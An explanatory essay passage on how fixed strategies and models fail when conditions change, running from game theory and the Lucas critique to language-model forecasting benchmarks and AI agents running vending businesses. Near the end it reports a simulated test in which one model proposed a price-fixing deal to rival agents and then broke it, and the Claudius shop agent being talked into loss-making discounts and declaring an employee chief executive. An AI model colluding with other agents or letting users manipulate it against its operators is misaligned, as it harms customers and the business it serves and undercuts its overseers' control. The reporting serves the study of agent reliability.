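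John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a strategy of this kind exists in every finite two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Write A(x, y) for the first player's average winnings when the players use strategies x and y. Then

max_x min_y A(x, y) = min_y max_x A(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against the best possible reply. The middle is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to. Because the two are equal, a player who uses the equilibrium strategy gets at least v on average, even against tactics nobody has thought of. In poker, v favors one seat because the players act in a fixed order. If they swap seats after every hand, the advantage cancels out, so a fixed equilibrium strategy does not lose on average.

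The guarantee covers only equilibrium strategies. A player who picks rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each loses an average of 0.1 points a round to someone who always plays paper. KataGo's frozen strategy had the same weakness on a larger scale.

Keeping a strategy fixed can lose a lot of capability, even if the strategy is an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who notices the pattern can switch to paper and win every round. The fixed strategy therefore earns an average of 1 point less per round. There is no loss if the opponent also plays the equilibrium.

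In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta applied the theory to poker and announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of the game with fixed bet sizes. Its strategy never changes, yet even a perfect opponent could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand.

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet, which creates too many possibilities to list. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. It started from a strategy for a simplified game that included only some bet sizes. Each night during the match, it worked out responses to some of the missing sizes that its opponents had been using. The rules never changed, but the program's model of the game was incomplete. An equilibrium strategy for the simplified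 game is not guaranteed to work well in the full one.

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the model is complete. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two players secretly agree to choose heads every time, a third who still chooses at random differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. A player who noticed would also choose heads and lose nothing. Pluribus, a later program from the Libratus researchers, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but no theorem guarantees that it won't lose on average, so the evidence for its strength is its winnings.

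Shared interests cause a different problem. When a phone call drops, one person should call back while the other waits, and either choice of caller is an equilibrium. Someone who always waits will reconnect with a partner who always calls, but not with one who also waits.

The guarantee also depends on the payoffs, as the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with altered payoffs illustrated. If a win with rock becomes worth 2 points, a player who still picks each move a third of the time will lose, on average, a third of a point per round to an opponent who always plays rock.

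### The Lucas critique

A government that sets economic policy has none of these protections. It deals with millions of people whose interests partly overlap with its own, and its policies change the conditions under which they make decisions. By the 1970s economists were choosing policies with large models fitted to past data. In general form, such a model is

y_next = F(y, x, θ, ε),

where y is the current state of the economy, x is government policy, ε is chance and θ is the set of fitted numbers. To compare two policies, economists changed x and left θ alone. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the effects of a policy. The numbers in θ summarize the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. A change in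 x therefore changes θ.

One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose families spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income that they expect to last, and nothing out of a windfall. If lasting differences account for two thirds of the variation in income, a line fitted to the data will show families spending 60 cents of each extra dollar. The model predicts that families will spend $600 of a $1,000 tax cut, but they will spend about $900 a year if the cut is permanent and almost nothing if it is a single rebate. The thermostat's estimate of heat loss was wrong in the same way: it fell between the correct values for an open window and a closed one.

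Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting, but attributed this to how forecasters used them. They refitted the equations often and rarely used data from before 1947. If an equation had missed in the same direction for several periods, they shifted its forecasts by the average error, much as a refinery controller does. This keeps the next forecast close to the truth, but it doesn't help predict the effects of an untried policy.

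### Inflation and unemployment

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, a relation in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. Suppose a country has had 2 percent inflation and 6 percent unemployment, and a model fitted to its history predicts that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by 0.5 points. Based on this model, the government could expect that raising inflation to 6 percent would permanently lower unemployment to 4 percent.

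But inflation creates jobs in this example only when it takes people by surprise. Prices rise faster than the wages that workers have already agreed to, so firms find it profitable to hire. Once workers expect 6 percent inflation, they ask for wages that keep up with it, and firms no longer have a reason to employ more people. The true relation is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

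If expected inflation closes half of the remaining gap each year, the results are:

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment predicted by the model | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 4% | 5.75% |
| 5 | 6% | 5.75% | 4% | 5.88% |

The model is exactly right in the first year, when a government is most likely to check it. After that, unemployment rises again while inflation stays high. To hold unemployment at 4 percent, the government would have to keep inflation 4 points above what people expected, which means raising inflation every year.

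The model leaves out expected inflation, and refitting the slope doesn't correct for that. After several years of 6 percent inflation, unemployment would be almost the same as at 2 percent inflation. A government that couldn't add variables to its model would conclude that inflation has no effect on unemployment, and that it could return to 2 percent inflation without raising unemployment. But people would now expect 6 percent inflation, so unemployment would jump to 8 percent in the first year.

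The Phillips curve, which describes a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, fitted American data well until the late 1960s. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how it seemed to disappear in the 1970s. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the trade-off would not last, and events seemed to prove them right. Inflation reached 12 percent in late 1974, and unemployment reached about 9 percent the following year. Inflation peaked again at more than 14 percent in March 1980, and unemployment rose to nearly 11 percent when the Federal Reserve forced inflation down.

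According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, Lawrence Klein, Alan Blinder and other economists whose models Lucas had attacked doubted that changes in behavior had caused much of the trouble, and they gave a different explanation. A jump in the price of oil can raise inflation and unemployment together, and oil prices had roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Expectations were changing in the same years, so we can't cleanly separate the two causes using the history of one decade.

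The main reply to Lucas is that the shifts are sometimes too small to matter in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the papers citing Lucas and reported in 1995 that they found almost no evidence of the critique in real data. Jesper Lindé answered in 2001 by simulating an economy in which people did respond to policy as Lucas described, and the usual statistical test often failed to detect the response in samples as short as those economists have. The lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to think the shifts are small. Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so a fixed relation may hold long enough to be useful for a modest change in policy. As of 2015, the French Treasury still used one model that was open to the critique, alongside another with explicit assumptions about how individuals make decisions.

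### Forecasts after the training data end

A language model's knowledge also comes from a period that has ended. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how quickly it goes out of date. They generated 31,510 questions from daily news stories published between January 2020 and December 2024, and put them to eight models without access to the news. Over the five years, average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent on true-or-false questions and from 58.3 to 51.7 percent on questions with four choices. Two of the strongest models had these scores on the four-choice questions:

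| Model | End of training data | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |

Accuracy began to fall before the training data ended, perhaps because the web did not yet have much text about the latest events. Questions about events before that point tested memory more than forecasting. Some of the fall came from models declining to answer, which counted as a mistake. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from a few months after its stated cut-off, so the turning point is also uncertain.

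Giving the models recent articles generally helped, but they still did worse on later questions. Most declined slightly even when they received the article that contained the answer. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations were out of date. But each year's questions came from different articles, so the later ones may have been harder.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, removed that uncertainty by training small models of the same size on web text from single years. They compared each model's prediction error on a given year's text with that of a model trained on that year. The excess error grew steadily with the gap between the years, and it grew faster for text written after the model's training year than for text written before it. The models differed in little besides the year of their training text, but the study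 measured how well they predicted words, not how well they performed tasks.

Performance doesn't always decline as the test material gets newer. Thomas and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news stories. The latest of those stories were from 2020, long before the models' training ended, so the improvement doesn't show how the models perform on events they had never read about.

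Newer experiments test the same model on the same questions with and without a search tool. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 models forecast 230 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on outcomes. Each model forecast each event again on several dates as it approached, and the search tool returned only news published by the date of the forecast. The score is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. Giving all outcomes equal probabilities would score 0.771.

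Without search, the average score stayed near 0.769 from the earliest forecasts of an event to the latest. With search, it improved from 0.670 to 0.606, and the improvements were largest when the most new evidence had appeared. The market's score improved more, from 0.597 to 0.438. Letting a model carry notes from one date to the next cut the typical cost of research by about a quarter, but it improved the forecasts of only half the models.

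*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 287 questions dated July 1, 2026. On its scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers "50 percent" scores 50. The models scored between 50.3 and 55.0 without search and between 51.8 and 58.4 with it. On the 54 questions that also had a market price, every model scored below the market when it had no search. With search, six of the eight scored within 3 points of the market, some above and some below.

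Leaked answers from later articles that the search tool returned by accident can't explain most of the gain, because an archive of pages captured before July 1 produced about four fifths of it by itself. The gain depended on how much a model read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3, which was among the models that read the most, gained 5.8 points.

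Search turned bad forecasts into good ones on 41 questions, but it turned good forecasts into bad ones on 11. Some models trusted a specific rumor about a launch date over a newer official statement. In another case, every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the models repeated the error. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) had also found that recent news sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models focused on rumors.

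The best AI systems may now match superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its complaint that AI systems may be copying market prices has independent support. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human and AI, and found none that reliably beat the market price it had been given.

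### Frozen knowledge is not a frozen ontology

In these experiments, the difference between forecasting with and without search is the loss from missing recent information, not from a fixed ontology. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' questions is whether British economic growth will exceed 0.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A model trained years earlier has every variable in that question and lacks only recent values. A model can also learn new concepts from its context, so one with frozen weights and a search tool can still extend its ontology while it works.

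Forecasting questions are also closed in one respect, because somebody has listed the possible outcomes in advance. The forecaster never has to notice an outcome missing from the list. The forecast also usually doesn't affect the event, so these benchmarks don't test the problem Lucas described.

### A shop with real customers

A shopkeeper does have that problem. Suppose 2 percent of customers ask for a refund, and the owner calculates that paying them all would cost less than checking their complaints. Once customers learn of the policy, far more than 2 percent will ask.

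Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries and adversarial suppliers. Each model's score is its average over five runs. The designers know how the simulated world works, so they could estimate that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, a ceiling nobody can calculate for a real shop.

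The simulation can also include rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three models ran competing machines on the same street and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real machines, and had installed seven in company offices by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One belonged to Project Vend, a trial with Anthropic in which a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, in 2025. Employees talked it into giving them discounts and selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

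Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase, after Anthropic switched to newer models and added software that always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which made prices higher and waits longer but more realistic.

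Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

This is useful evidence that an agent with frozen weights can improve a great deal when people revise its tools and procedures, as engineers do in a refinery. It doesn't show which revision mattered most, because Anthropic changed several things at once and had no control that kept the old arrangements. Some of the improvement may also have come from customers getting tired of asking for discounts. The models are now more than a year old, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current agents.

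Some of the remaining failures came from facts that the agents did not apply. For example, they were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. That one fact was enough for them to cancel the plan immediately.

In another case, a vote among customers about a name turned into a vote about who ran the business. Anthropic's staff were choosing a name for the chief executive agent, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, so the people running the trial had to take back control. Claudius had the concepts of a name, a vote and a chief executive, but the subject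 of the vote had changed, and a simulator would test for such a change only if its designers had thought of it.
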